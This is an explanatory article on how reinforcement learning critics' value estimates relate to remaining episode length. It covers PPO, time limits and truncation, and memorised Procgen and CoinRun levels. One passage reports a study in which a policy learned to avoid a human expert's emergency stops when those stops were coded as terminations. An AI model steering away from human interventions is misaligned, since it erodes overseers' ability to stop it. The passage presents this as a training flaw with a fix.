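# Learned value estimates as indicators of remaining episode length and agent behaviour in reinforcement learning

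## Value functions, critics and episodes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list world-class play at Go, chess and StarCraft among its successes, along with drone control and the tuning of large language models. Many of these agents have one part that chooses actions and another, the value function, that predicts how much reward is still to come. The value function mainly serves to make training the first part less noisy.

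That prediction is a single number, available at every step of a game or task. It ought to be higher for an agent one step from its goal than for one fifty steps away, and lower for an agent about to starve. Does it reflect the time or resources the agent has left? Can an observer use it to work out what the agent is doing, or why it fails?

### A corridor with a reward at its end

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of six cells, numbered 1 to 6. It starts in cell 1 and at every step moves one cell left or right, except that a left move in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 6 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

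The state is a description of the situation complete enough to determine the probabilities of what happens next. Here the cell number is enough. The observation is the part of the state the agent receives as input, and it can contain much less information. For example, a camera that shows only the nearby walls gives the same picture in cells 2, 3 and 4. The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, usually by giving each action a probability. An episode is one run from the start to the ending.

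The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step t to the end of the episode, with later rewards weighted down:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. Practitioners use it because rewards far in the future are hard to predict and make learning slow. Jaeger and Geiger note that discounting distorts the objective, and they report 0.99 as a common first setting. The corridor example will use 0.9 so that the differences between cells are easy to see. An agent that walks straight from cell 1 to cell 6 makes five moves and receives a reward only on the last, so its return at the start is 0.9⁴, or 0.656.

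The true value of a state is the average return that the agent would collect from there if it kept following its policy π:

V^π(s) = E[ rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + … | sₜ = s ]

The E stands for an average over all the ways the run could go, given chance in the environment and in the policy. The superscript marks the policy, because a value depends on the policy as well as the cell. In the same corridor, cell 1 has a value of 0.656 for an agent that always moves right and 0.513 for an agent that steps backwards one time in five.

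### Why the agent gets a critic

An agent can learn a policy without any value function. The simplest method, REINFORCE, runs the policy and raises the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. This works on average but is very noisy. Jaeger and Geiger describe a chess program that plays a perfect opening, blunders in the middle game and loses. The update then makes the good opening moves less likely too. The corridor has a milder version of the problem. Every completed run there ends in a positive return, so a step to the left also becomes more likely whenever the agent reaches the end afterwards. Steps to the right get a larger increase, but the policy comes to favour them only over many runs.

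The usual cure is to subtract a baseline, a number that depends on the state but not on the action. Subtracting it does not bias the update on average, and it often cuts the noise. With the true value as the baseline, what remains is an estimate of the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the agent does on average in that state:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here Q^π(s, a) is the average return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the agent that steps backwards one time in five, cell 3 has a value of 0.683. Stepping right from there has a value of 0.723 and stepping left 0.526, so the advantages are +0.04 and −0.157. The update now makes stepping right more likely and stepping left less likely. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes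 the advantage as almost the least noisy training signal available to this kind of method.

Jaeger and Geiger give another reason for subtracting the value from the return. When rewards come often, raw returns give actions near the end of an episode a much weaker training signal than actions near the beginning, because fewer rewards remain to be collected. Subtracting the value removes this effect. To do this, the value function has to track the time left, at least in tasks of this sort.

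Nobody hands the agent V^π, of course. It has to learn an approximation, V, and the network that computes V is the critic. The policy, in the same vocabulary, is the actor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this arrangement to Barto and colleagues, who used a two-part system to balance a pole in 1983. The two parts meet in a quantity called the one-step prediction error, or TD error (for "temporal difference"):

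δₜ = rₜ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The last term is the critic's prediction before the step. The other two are the reward received and the discounted prediction from the new state. If the episode has just ended, the value of the new state counts as zero. A positive δ means the step turned out better than predicted.

In the basic actor-critic method, the actor and the critic both learn from the error δₜ. The critic adds a fraction α of the error to its estimate, V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α·δₜ, and the actor makes the action it just took more likely if δₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

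Suppose the corridor's critic is a list of numbers, one per cell, all starting at 0. Suppose also that α is 0.5 and the agent always moves right. In the first episode only the last step produces an error, and the estimate for cell 5 rises to 0.5. In the second episode the estimate for cell 4 also rises, because the estimate for cell 5 is no longer 0. Nonzero estimates spread backwards from the reward by one cell per episode.

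| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value, always right | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| True value, one step in five backwards | 0.513 | 0.584 | 0.683 | 0.803 | 0.945 |
| Critic after two episodes, always right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.750 |

After two episodes the critic's estimates are already higher for cells nearer the reward, but they are far from the true values. A neural network would not leave some estimates at exactly zero, because an update for one cell also changes its output for similar cells. The errors affect the actor's training. If the agent stepped left from cell 3 at this point, the TD error would be 0 and the step would look harmless, although its true advantage under the always-right policy is −0.154.

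The 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues makes the general point: the TD error is an unbiased estimate of the advantage if the critic equals the true value, and otherwise it generally biases the update. They regard bias as worse than noise, because more data averages noise away but can leave a biased method stuck at a poor solution. Their compromise, generalized advantage estimation, adds up a run of TD errors with shrinking weights:

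Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0 this is the single TD error, which has little noise but is biased by the critic's mistakes. With λ = 1 the sum equals the observed return minus V(sₜ), and the critic's mistakes no longer bias the result, but it is noisier. In practice λ lies between 0 and 1.

Schulman and colleagues also treat γ as a way to reduce noise in a task whose real objective is the undiscounted total reward. A critic's output is therefore an estimate of a discounted sum, even when the designers care about the whole score.

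### PPO, and what happens to the critic afterwards

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is among the most widely used actor-critic methods. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a loop. Several copies of the agent run the current policy for a fixed number of steps, often far fewer than a whole episode. The algorithm then computes an advantage estimate for each step, using the critic's output in place of the missing rewards if the data ends before the episode does. It updates the actor and critic in several passes over the same data, then discards the data and repeats.

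Reusing the data is risky because the policy drifts away from the one that collected it. PPO therefore takes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the version with this limit averaged 0.82 and the version without it −0.39. The critic is trained by regression to minimise the squared difference between V(sₜ) and a target. In Jaeger and Geiger's account of PPO, the target is a blend of the observed rewards and the critic's later outputs.

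Jaeger and Geiger write that actor-critic methods use the value network, or critic, only during training and discard it when the agent is deployed. The critic can even take inputs that the policy never gets, such as the simulator's internal data. An observer can still run the critic alongside the trained agent and plot its output, but in a PPO agent that output has no effect on the next action.

By contrast, a Q-learning agent has no separate actor. It estimates Q(s, a) for every available action and takes the one with the highest estimate, apart from some random moves for exploration during training. In cell 3 of the corridor, with correct estimates for the always-right policy, it compares 0.81 for right with 0.656 for left and goes right. The estimates therefore cause the behaviour, but only the differences between them affect the choice. If every estimate in a cell were too high by the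 same amount, the agent would act exactly as before, but an observer who watched only the level of the estimates would misjudge how well things were going.

A few newer designs do not fully separate the actor from the critic. *Actor-Critic without Actor* (2025) drops the actor network and generates actions by following the critic's gradient through a denoising process. In such an agent, the critic whose value estimates are being read also steers the behaviour.

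### True value, critic output, hidden layers, policy

"The agent's value" can refer to several things, and a result about one of them does not automatically hold for the others.

The true value is a property of a policy in an environment, whether or not any network represents it. One can calculate it in the corridor, but in a real game one estimates it by letting the agent play on from the same position many times and averaging the returns.

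The critic's output approximates the true value, and its inputs limit how accurate it can be. If the corridor's critic receives only the camera image that shows walls, it must give cells 2, 3 and 4 the same value. When it is trained on complete returns from the always-right policy, the value that minimises its squared error is the average for those cells, 0.813. The true value rises with every step through them, while the critic's output stays flat. A time limit that the observation does not show causes a similar problem.

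A network's hidden layers, the intermediate activations from which it computes its output, can hold information that the output does not. For example, with γ at 0.9, a position one step from a reward of 0.9 and a position two steps from a reward of 1 are both worth 0.9. A perfect critic returns the same number for both, but its hidden layers may still distinguish them. Researchers look for such information with probes, small models that they train to read a chosen quantity from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the quantity, but not that the output depends on it.

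The policy may not use information that the critic needs. The best policy for the corridor is to always move right, which doesn't require the agent's position, but the critic needs the position to estimate values correctly. Some PPO agents have separate actor and critic networks, while others have two outputs on top of shared layers. With shared layers, training the critic may well put the agent's position into activations that the actor also receives, but the actor's output may still not depend on it.

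States with the same value can also require different actions. For example, an agent might be in the middle of a corridor with a reward at either the left or the right end, and its observation shows which. The true value is the same in both cases, but the correct actions are opposite, so the critic's output doesn't indicate which way the agent should move.

An observer who infers an agent's behaviour from a PPO critic assumes that the critic and the policy depend on the same features of the situation, even though they are trained on different objectives. This is plausible in many tasks because both learn from the same episodes, but the algorithm does not guarantee it.

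## What a value estimate implies about remaining time

If a critic's output equals the true value exactly, an observer who also knows the rewards and the discount factor can solve the value formula for the implied steps, the number of remaining steps that would produce that value. The formula differs between a game with one reward at the end, a task with a penalty for every step, and a task that rewards every step survived.

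### One reward at the goal

If a task pays a single reward R on arrival and nothing before, the arrival time T is the only thing that discounting can act on:

V(s) = R · E[γ^T]

*GTRL* (2026), a paper on agents that learn to reach whatever goal they receive, uses this form with R = 1. It sets γ^∞ to 0, so a run that never arrives adds nothing to the average. In a task without randomness the average drops out and V = R·γ^T. Taking logarithms gives the implied steps:

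T = ln(V/R) / ln γ

This version discounts the reward once for every step, including the step that earns it. The six-cell corridor uses the other common convention, which leaves the reward for the current step undiscounted. Cell 1, five moves from the end, therefore has a value of 0.9⁴ rather than 0.9⁵, and an observer has to add one to the number of steps calculated from the value. With dozens of steps left the difference hardly matters, and the numbers below use γ^T.

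In Ninja, a platform game, reaching the goal is worth 10 points. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare two levels that take an agent 24 and 50 steps. With their discount factor of 0.999, the true values at the start are about 9.76 and 9.51. Over the longer level, the value climbs from 9.51 to 10 and stays within about 0.003 of a straight line, because with γ so close to 1 and T steps remaining, γ^T is almost the same as 1 − (1−γ)T. With γ = 0.9, the two starting values would be 0.80 and 0.05, and the value would stay near zero for most of the longer level, then rise steeply.

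A straight curve is easy to read by eye, but each step adds only about 0.01 to it. If a critic's estimate is 0.1 too high at 24 steps from the goal, the formula gives 14 steps, and if it is 0.1 too low, the formula gives 34. A 1% error in the value changes the implied steps by about ten when γ is 0.999 and by about one when γ is 0.99. However, a lower discount factor makes estimates far from the goal unreliable. At γ = 0.99 and 500 steps from a goal worth 10, the true value is 0.07, and ordinary network error is easily larger than that. Many training programs also rescale the rewards, as Raileanu and Fergus did, so an observer has to rescale R in the same way before using the formula.

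Researchers who train agents to reach arbitrary goals rely on this conversion. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning from Sub-Optimal Data on Metric Spaces* (2024) uses it to turn estimating the best possible value into a shortest-path problem. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the converted values as distances for planning and reports that they are reliable for judging which states are easy to reach.

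Distances also give a simple way to check the estimates, because a trip through a third state can't be shorter than the shortest trip. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) expresses this rule in terms of values, with a reward of 1 at the goal. The best value for going from s to g is then at least the best value from s to w times the best value from w to g. If three learned estimates break this rule, at least one of them is wrong.

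The discussion above concerns the optimal policy. A PPO critic estimates the value of the agent's own policy, so the number of remaining steps implied by its estimate reflects the route the agent takes, including any detours.

### A cost or a reward at every step

Some designers charge the agent 1 for every step until it arrives. With n steps left the value is a sum of discounted costs:

V = −(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = −(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ)

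*Test-Time Graph Search* also gives the inverse of this formula. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) uses a reward of −1 per step and no discount, so the value is the negative of the number of steps.

A task that pays 1 for every step survived, such as keeping a pole upright, has the same sum with the sign reversed.

| Reward scheme | True value with n steps left | Implied steps |
|---|---|---|
| R on reaching the goal | R·γⁿ | ln(V/R) / ln γ |
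| −1 per step until the goal | −(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ) | ln(1 + (1−γ)·V) / ln γ |
| −1 per step, no discount | −n | −V |
| +1 per step survived | (1−γⁿ)/(1−γ) | ln(1 − (1−γ)·V) / ln γ |

A rising value curve means that less time remains for an agent heading towards a goal, but that more time remains for an agent rewarded for surviving.

Discounted rewards of 1 per step also can't add up to more than 1/(1−γ), however long the agent lasts. This limit is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

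| Steps left | 10 | 100 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at γ = 0.99 | 9.6 | 63.4 | 95.1 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Value at γ = 0.999 | 10.0 | 95.2 | 259.3 | 393.6 | 632.3 |

At γ = 0.99, the values of 300 and 500 remaining steps differ by about 4 points out of 100. If the critic is off by 1 point at 300 steps, its estimate implies between about 280 and 320 steps. At 500 steps, an estimate 1 point too low implies about 408 steps, and an estimate 1 point too high exceeds the ceiling of 100, where the formula has no solution. Jaeger and Geiger describe the discount factor as limiting the time horizon that the algorithm effectively optimises for. The same limit applies to an observer using such a critic, who can tell 10 steps from 100 but not 500 from 1,000.

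### When a delay and a risk look the same

Suppose a game gives one reward, at the goal, and γ = 0.999. If the critic's estimate drops from 94% of that reward to 85% a moment later, the number of remaining steps implied by the formula rises from 62 to 162. The agent may have fallen off a ledge and have to climb back.

But the agent may also have run into danger. If runs can fail, the value splits into two factors:

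V = R · P(arrives) · E[γ^T, given that it arrives]

If the distance stays at 62 steps but the chance of arriving drops from 100% to about 90%, the value falls by the same amount, so the two cases cannot be distinguished from the value alone. *GTRL* offers an interpretation of discounting that explains this. If an episode ended at random with probability 1−γ at every step, the value with R = 1 would be the probability of reaching the goal before that happened. At γ = 0.999, one extra step therefore lowers the value as much as an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of dying.

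The one-step prediction error doesn't reveal the cause of the fall either. If the fall happens in a single step and R is 10, the error is about −0.91 whatever the cause. The values after the fall can be more informative. While an agent walks a longer route, an accurate value climbs back by about 0.1% per step for a long time. If the agent survives a danger, its value jumps back up once the danger has passed. An observer can often tell these patterns apart from the whole curve, but not from two neighbouring frames.

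### Uncertain arrival times

An agent that always arrives may still take a different time on each run, and the formula then underestimates the average time. The curve γ^T falls steeply at first and then flattens, so a run that arrives early raises the average value more than an equally late run lowers it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of γ^T is at least as high as γ^T at the average time, and a higher value implies fewer remaining steps.

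If an agent reaches a goal after either 10 or 1,000 steps with equal probability, the mean is 505 steps. At γ = 0.999, the value is 0.679R, the average of 0.990R and 0.368R, which implies about 387 steps. The implied number of steps falls to 79 at γ = 0.99 and 17 at γ = 0.9, getting closer to 10 as the discount factor decreases.

The corridor is a milder case. The agent that steps backwards one time in five has a value of 0.513 in cell 1, which implies 7.3 moves, but the agent takes 7.8 on average.

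*An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025), a model of how people weigh delayed rewards, contains a short proof for the case of two possible dates two steps apart. A reward that may come early or late has a higher expected value than a reward fixed at the average date. *Optimal strategies for the growth of dual-seeded lattice structures* (2025) makes the general connection while applying reinforcement learning to growing lattices. With a suitable reward, the discounted value, rescaled, is the probability generating function of the arrival time, a function that encodes the whole distribution of T and not only its mean. When γ is close to 1 the mean dominates, and the first correction is easy to write down:

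implied steps ≈ E[T] − ½·|ln γ|·Var(T)

For the agent with 10 or 1,000 steps remaining at γ = 0.999, the variance is 245,025 and the correction is about 123 steps. Subtracting the correction from the mean of 505 gives an implied time of 382 steps, close to the exact value of 387. The gap between the mean and the implied time grows with the spread of arrival times, so an observer who doesn't know the spread can't tell how large the gap is.

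An undiscounted cost of 1 per step avoids the problem. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026) gives the standard result that the expected total cost then equals the expected arrival time, if the policy is certain to arrive eventually. The agent above would have a value of −505. If the cost per step is discounted, the gap returns and the implied number of steps is again 387.

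### Large rewards, many rewards and half-trained critics

The formula for a goal reward needs R, but in many games the observer doesn't know which reward the agent is heading for. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* that a high value can mean a small reward soon or a large one later. It can also mean that the estimate has had more training.

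Early in training, a value estimate can greatly overstate the remaining time. After two episodes, the corridor critic's estimate for cell 4 is 0.225, which implies about 15 moves to the end, but the cell is two moves away.

Masset and colleagues propose learning several values at once, each with its own discount factor. With one reward at a fixed distance, two are enough:

T = ln(V₁/V₂) / ln(γ₁/γ₂)

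The reward R cancels, as does anything else that scales both values equally. In the corridor, two critics with the same learning rate and different discount factors give the right distance for cell 4 after only two episodes, because both estimates are too low by the same factor. The method also distinguishes a longer route from a lower chance of arriving. If the agent whose value fell from 94% to 85% had a second critic with γ = 0.99, that critic's output would have been 54% of the reward before the fall. It would then drop to 20% if the route had grown by 100 steps, but only to 49% if the distance were the same and the agent's chance of arriving had dropped.

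Two discount factors still can't handle an uncertain arrival time. For the agent with 10 or 1,000 steps to go, the pair 0.999 and 0.99 gives 45 steps, which is even further from the mean than the estimate from a single factor. Masset and colleagues note that with many discount factors, the values form an invertible transform of the expected reward at every future moment, so a simple linear decoder can recover the timing. They tested the idea on a track of 15 states, where the size and position of the reward changed from episode to episode. A decoder given the values for the factors 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 could predict when the reward would come whatever its size, even before learning had converged. Most trained agents have one critic with one discount factor, so this method can rarely be used on an existing agent.

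When there are many rewards to collect, the value may not describe remaining time at all. If a level has three coins worth 1 each, lying 10, 20 and 30 steps away along the agent's route, and γ = 0.99, the value is about 2.46 whether the episode ends at the last coin or continues for another thousand steps. The survival formula would wrongly convert this value into about two and a half remaining steps. As the agent walks, the value rises by about 1% per step and drops by about 1 at every coin, until it reaches zero at the last one. The overall fall is a sign of progress, because the value measures the rewards left within the horizon. Similarly, in a survival game that rewards achievements but not steps survived, an agent with no achievements left to earn has a value near zero, however healthy it is.

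### Episodes that end by the clock

An episode terminates when the task itself ends, as when the agent reaches a goal or drops a pole. Training programs also cut episodes off, often after a fixed number of steps such as 1,000, to give the agent fresh starting positions. Whether the value reflects such a time limit depends on how the program handles it. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) examines the options.

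Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, as in a race to cover the greatest distance in 300 steps. The true value then depends on the time remaining, because an agent with 5 steps left can collect less reward than an agent in the same position with 250 left. A critic whose input includes the position but not the time remaining must assign both the same value.

Pardo and colleagues attribute the problem to the training target. In the one-step update, the target is r + γ·V(s′), which includes the critic's own next estimate (bootstrapping), but when the episode ends, the target is r alone. A critic that isn't given the time sees the same state sometimes in the middle of an episode and sometimes at the limit, so it receives conflicting targets for the same input and learns a kind of average. That average also depends on the agent's behaviour. An agent that stands still for an entire episode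 of T steps experiences the ending in its starting position once in T steps, while an agent that always walks away never experiences it there.

InvertedPendulum is a pole-balancing task with a limit of 1,000 steps and a reward of 1 per step, so the true value for an agent that never drops the pole follows the survival formula. At γ = 0.99, it stays near 100 for most of the episode and then falls over the last few hundred steps. Without discounting, it falls in a straight line from 1,000 to 0. Pardo and colleagues trained one PPO agent as usual and another with the remaining time, scaled to run from −1 to 1, as an extra input. The critic with the extra input soon learned the right decline, exponential with discounting and linear without it, while the ordinary critic slowly learned a constant.

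Such a constant is a misleading indicator of remaining time. If a critic learns from complete returns and every remaining time from 1 to 1,000 steps is equally common, the constant with the smallest squared error at γ = 0.99 is 90.1. This value implies about 230 remaining steps, both when 1,000 steps remain and at the last step.

The average can also include rewards the agent no longer has time to reach. Pardo and colleagues trained a table of values by Q-learning, with γ = 0.99, on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move gives a reward of −1, staying put gives 0, and the episode ends after three steps. When the table leaves out the time remaining, the cell next to the larger goal settles at 49. Every cell further out gets two thirds of its best neighbour's discounted value, minus 1 for the move, because the episode ends first one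 time in three. By this rule, a cell four moves from both goals would be worth about 12, although the best an agent can do from there in three steps is stay put and collect 0. The agent with this table still heads for the nearest goal, whereas an agent with a separate table for each remaining time learns to stay put when it can't reach a goal in time.

In some tasks, an agent can't act optimally unless it knows how much time remains. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can stay in state A for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1, but it can't leave B and receives a reward of -1 on every later step. The best policy is to jump on the last step, but an agent that can't tell the steps apart does best by never jumping. In another example, a driver in a queue of cars, nine slots from the exit, can wait, with a 50% chance of moving up, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving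 up and a 10% chance of crashing. PPO with the remaining time as an input adjusted its risk-taking to the distance and the time left. Standard PPO learned a fixed behaviour that differed between random seeds.

The same change helped on larger tasks. Pardo and colleagues tested PPO on 19 simulated robot-control tasks with ten random seeds each, and found that it performed better and more stably on many of them when given the remaining time as an input. At γ = 0.99, the two versions often performed about equally at first, but standard PPO fell behind as it improved, apparently because better agents survive long enough to hit the time limit more often. At γ = 1, standard PPO often diverged drastically, since undiscounted returns make the conflict between targets much larger.

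The clock also changed the policies' behaviour. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, the agent with the clock learned to throw itself forward just before the end of a 300-step episode, which the authors call a "photo finish". Without the clock or discounting, the agent learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright. So if such a robot lunges at step 295, the critic's value estimate may be correct for a task that is about to end.

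### Training past the cut-off

The lunge is no use if the robot ought to keep hopping. In such a task the limit exists only for the convenience of training, and Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping at the cut-off. At a real termination the target stays r. At a time-out it becomes r + γ·V(s′), as on any other step. The value then satisfies

V(s) = E[ rewards until the cut-off + γ^(steps to the cut-off) · V(state at the cut-off) ]

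and the cut-off no longer marks an end. For a balanced pole at γ = 0.99 the value is 100 at every step, because V = 1 + γ·V has that solution whatever the clock shows. The implied steps are infinite. That is the correct answer for a pole that never falls, and it contains nothing about the step at which the program will stop the episode. An observer who wants to know when the episode will be cut off cannot get it from this critic, and the designers meant it to be so.

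The method worked even when training episodes were much shorter than test episodes. Agents trained on Hopper with 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. With 300-step training episodes on Hopper and on a two-legged walker, bootstrapping at the cut-off clearly beat standard PPO, including a version trained with the default limit of 1,000 steps. In a task where a ball pushes a cube to one target after another, agents trained on 50-step episodes performed well across 1,000 steps. With bootstrapping, the agent in the two-goal grid always headed for the goal worth 50.

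The authors also caution that bootstrapping at the cut-off only works if the estimate for the last state is reliable. An agent that always starts in the same place and always stops after 50 steps may never explore the states beyond that point, so they suggest starting episodes from varied positions.

The distinction is now part of standard tools such as *Gymnasium* (2024), a widely used software interface for training environments, which reports termination and truncation (its name for a time limit) as separate signals. *Gymnasium* illustrates the difference with a race. If the last lap counts as a termination, the agent should plan for exactly the set number of laps, but if it counts as a truncation, the agent has reason to drive as though the race went on. Anyone interpreting a critic's output near the end of an episode needs to know which signal the training code used.

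Mistakes in handling time limits still distort value estimates. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) deals with robot arms whose trials are stopped by hand or by a timer. Treating every timed-out trial as one that would never have succeeded makes the value estimate too pessimistic. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead lets episodes run past the limit until the missing rewards are negligible. The discounted rewards after k further steps can't total more than γᵏ·r_max/(1−γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, keeping the missing part below 1 takes about 458 extra steps, and keeping it below 0.1 takes about 687. An observer checking an estimate against real returns needs just as many extra steps for the same precision.

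A wrongly marked ending can also change behaviour, even when no reward depends on it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies a policy that a human expert can interrupt with an emergency stop. When the program treated the stop as a termination, the policy learned to avoid interventions above all else and its success rate collapsed, although the researchers had set the penalty for an intervention to zero. Ending the episode acted as a penalty because the agent lost all the reward it could have collected afterwards. Marking the stop as a truncation restores the value of the next state to the critic's target.

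A critic may have information about the remaining time even when its input doesn't include a clock. Pardo and colleagues list reasons why ordinary agents often cope without one. The time limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, or the discount factor so small that not knowing the remaining time hardly matters. The agent may seldom see the same state at two different remaining times. The observation may also contain something that changes with elapsed time, such as the distance a robot has covered. A critic with such a clue can track the remaining time quite closely, and its value curve alone isn't enough to identify the source of that information.

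## Value curves that follow the length of memorised levels

In a procedurally generated game, the scenery can be a clue to a level's length. Procgen is a benchmark of 16 small video games that build each level from a numbered seed, which determines the layout, the background and the positions of enemies and objects. In the usual test, an agent trains on 200 levels of one game and then plays new levels. The agent repeats the same 200 levels many times during training, so its critic can learn which backgrounds belong to short levels and which to long ones.

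Raileanu and Fergus found signs that value estimates follow the length of memorised levels in the game Ninja, where the goal is out of sight to the right at the start. They compared two levels, 24 and 50 steps long, that begin with the agent, bombs and platform in the same places. The best first action in both is to move right, but one level has a black background and the other a blue one. A PPO agent trained on 200 levels gave the shorter level a higher value, which matches the order of the true values. The network received a single small image and had no memory of earlier frames, so the difference had to come from the scenery.

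They also plotted the critic's output over a full run through one Ninja level. The curve for the agent trained on 200 levels was nearly linear in the episode step, like the true value, while the curve for a PPO agent trained on 10,000 levels was not. They found the same difference on single levels of CoinRun, Climber and Jumper, three other games in which the agent runs or climbs through a level it can only partly see.

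### How a background can replace a clock

The critic's training target is the return from one particular level. Suppose the network treated the two Ninja openings as the same picture, and both levels came up equally often. As with the corridor's camera image, the best estimate would be the average of the two true values, about 9.64, which implies 37 remaining steps in both levels. To reduce the error further, the network has to tell the levels apart, and the background is an easy way to do it. Raileanu and Fergus add that the background also varies slightly within a level, so it can indicate the agent's position.

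In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) give a general version of this argument. They split the value in a given level into the average over all levels in which the agent could have made the same observations and a remainder specific to that level. When the remainder isn't zero, the critic can reach zero error on its training levels only if its hidden layers contain enough information to identify the level.

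They also tested whether the network encodes which level the agent is playing. They trained PPO agents on 200 Procgen levels and fitted a linear classifier to the last layer shared by the actor and critic. The classifier identified the current level with 49% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for guessing. This is good evidence that the shared layer distinguishes levels, though, as with any probe, the critic's output may not depend on that distinction. Backgrounds differ so much between levels that the network could pass on enough colour information to identify them without having learned anything about level length.

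Memorisation gets harder with more levels. Raileanu and Fergus trained their agents for 25 million steps, or 125,000 steps per level with 200 levels and 2,500 with 10,000. In 2,500 steps, an agent could complete a Ninja level of 24 to 50 steps about 50 to 100 times.

*Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Moon, Lee and Song, 2022) concludes that critics memorise more when they train on more levels, which seems to conflict with the comparison by Raileanu and Fergus. Moon and colleagues measured whether an update that improves the estimate for one state also improves it for another, using the cosine between the two gradients. The average cosine fell as the number of levels rose to 200. They explain that the critic gets less data per level and fits the states it has visited one by one. The two results could both be right, because this experiment ends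 at 200 levels, where Raileanu and Fergus's comparison begins, and memorising individual states is different from recalling how long a level is.

### A hundred levels of CoinRun

In 2020 another team compared agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. The value estimate of a PPO agent trained on a fixed set of 100 levels rose smoothly over the episode. The researchers took this as a sign that the network had memorised the number of steps to the end. The estimate relied mostly on irrelevant objects in the background.

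They then trained two agents at each of seven training set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels, and tested every agent on 10,000 levels drawn from its training set and 10,000 new ones. Two researchers, who were not shown the number of training levels, also examined eight features of each agent's hidden layer. They rated how consistently each feature responded to the same kind of object and whether its influence on the value made sense. For example, a feature that raised the value because of a background object counted against the agent.

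| Training levels | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training levels completed | 99.97% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Unseen levels completed | 63% | 74% | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| Features judged interpretable, mean of four ratings | 20% | 14% | 68% | 84% |
| Lowest and highest rating | 4–53% | 10–21% | 54–90% | 70–96% |

The agents trained on 100 levels completed almost all of those levels but failed more than a third of the new ones. The researchers used these results to support their diversity hypothesis, that a network tends to form interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data are varied enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the layer with the clearest features was one that located objects. The researchers reason that without enough variety, training does not favour general features, because memorising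 specific ones works as well. They expect enough variety to produce interpretable features often but not always.

The researchers acknowledged three weaknesses in their ratings. The ratings were subjective, and the two researchers gave one of the 100-level agents 52.5% and 8.75%. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which can exaggerate a trend. Finally, they were not fully blind, because a smooth value curve revealed that an agent had trained on few levels. They regard the ratings as illustrative and the hypothesis as highly unproven.

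The last of these flaws, that a rater could guess the size of the training set from the smoothness of the value graphs, implies that smoothness varied with the number of levels in more than one hand-picked example. This observation is informal, but it covers more agents than the published curves do.

### Length, difficulty or visible progress

The claim that the critic recalls a level's length is based on only a few curves, from one level per game, and a rising curve has other possible explanations.

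Risk lowers a value just as distance does, and an agent that has survived half a level has only half of its dangers left. Suppose an agent has a 0.2% chance of dying at every step of a 50-step Ninja level. Its true value then rises from about 8.6 to 10 in an almost straight line, and most of the rise comes from risk. PPO's average score on the 200 Ninja levels it trained on was 7.3 out of 10, so the agent failed in more than a quarter of its runs.

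Difficulty also complicates the comparison between levels. Taking 50 steps instead of 24 changes the true value by 0.25, whereas the true values of a level that the agent always completes and one that it completes half the time differ by about 5. Raileanu and Fergus measured the spread of the critic's estimates for the opening frames of 200 training levels in Climber, Jumper and Ninja, which they chose because the effect is easiest to see in those games. The spread generally shrank as the number of training levels grew. This is broader evidence than a single curve, and it supports the view that a critic trained on few levels can distinguish them from the first frame. But the estimates could differ because of length, difficulty or both, and difficulty can change the true value much more.

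The CoinRun agents are a clearer example of value depending on remaining episode length. Those trained on 100 levels completed 99.97% of their runs, so the chance of failing can hardly explain why the value rises over an episode. With γ at 0.999, nearly all of the change in the true value came from the number of steps remaining. A critic that tracks the true value accurately must therefore have some information about that number.

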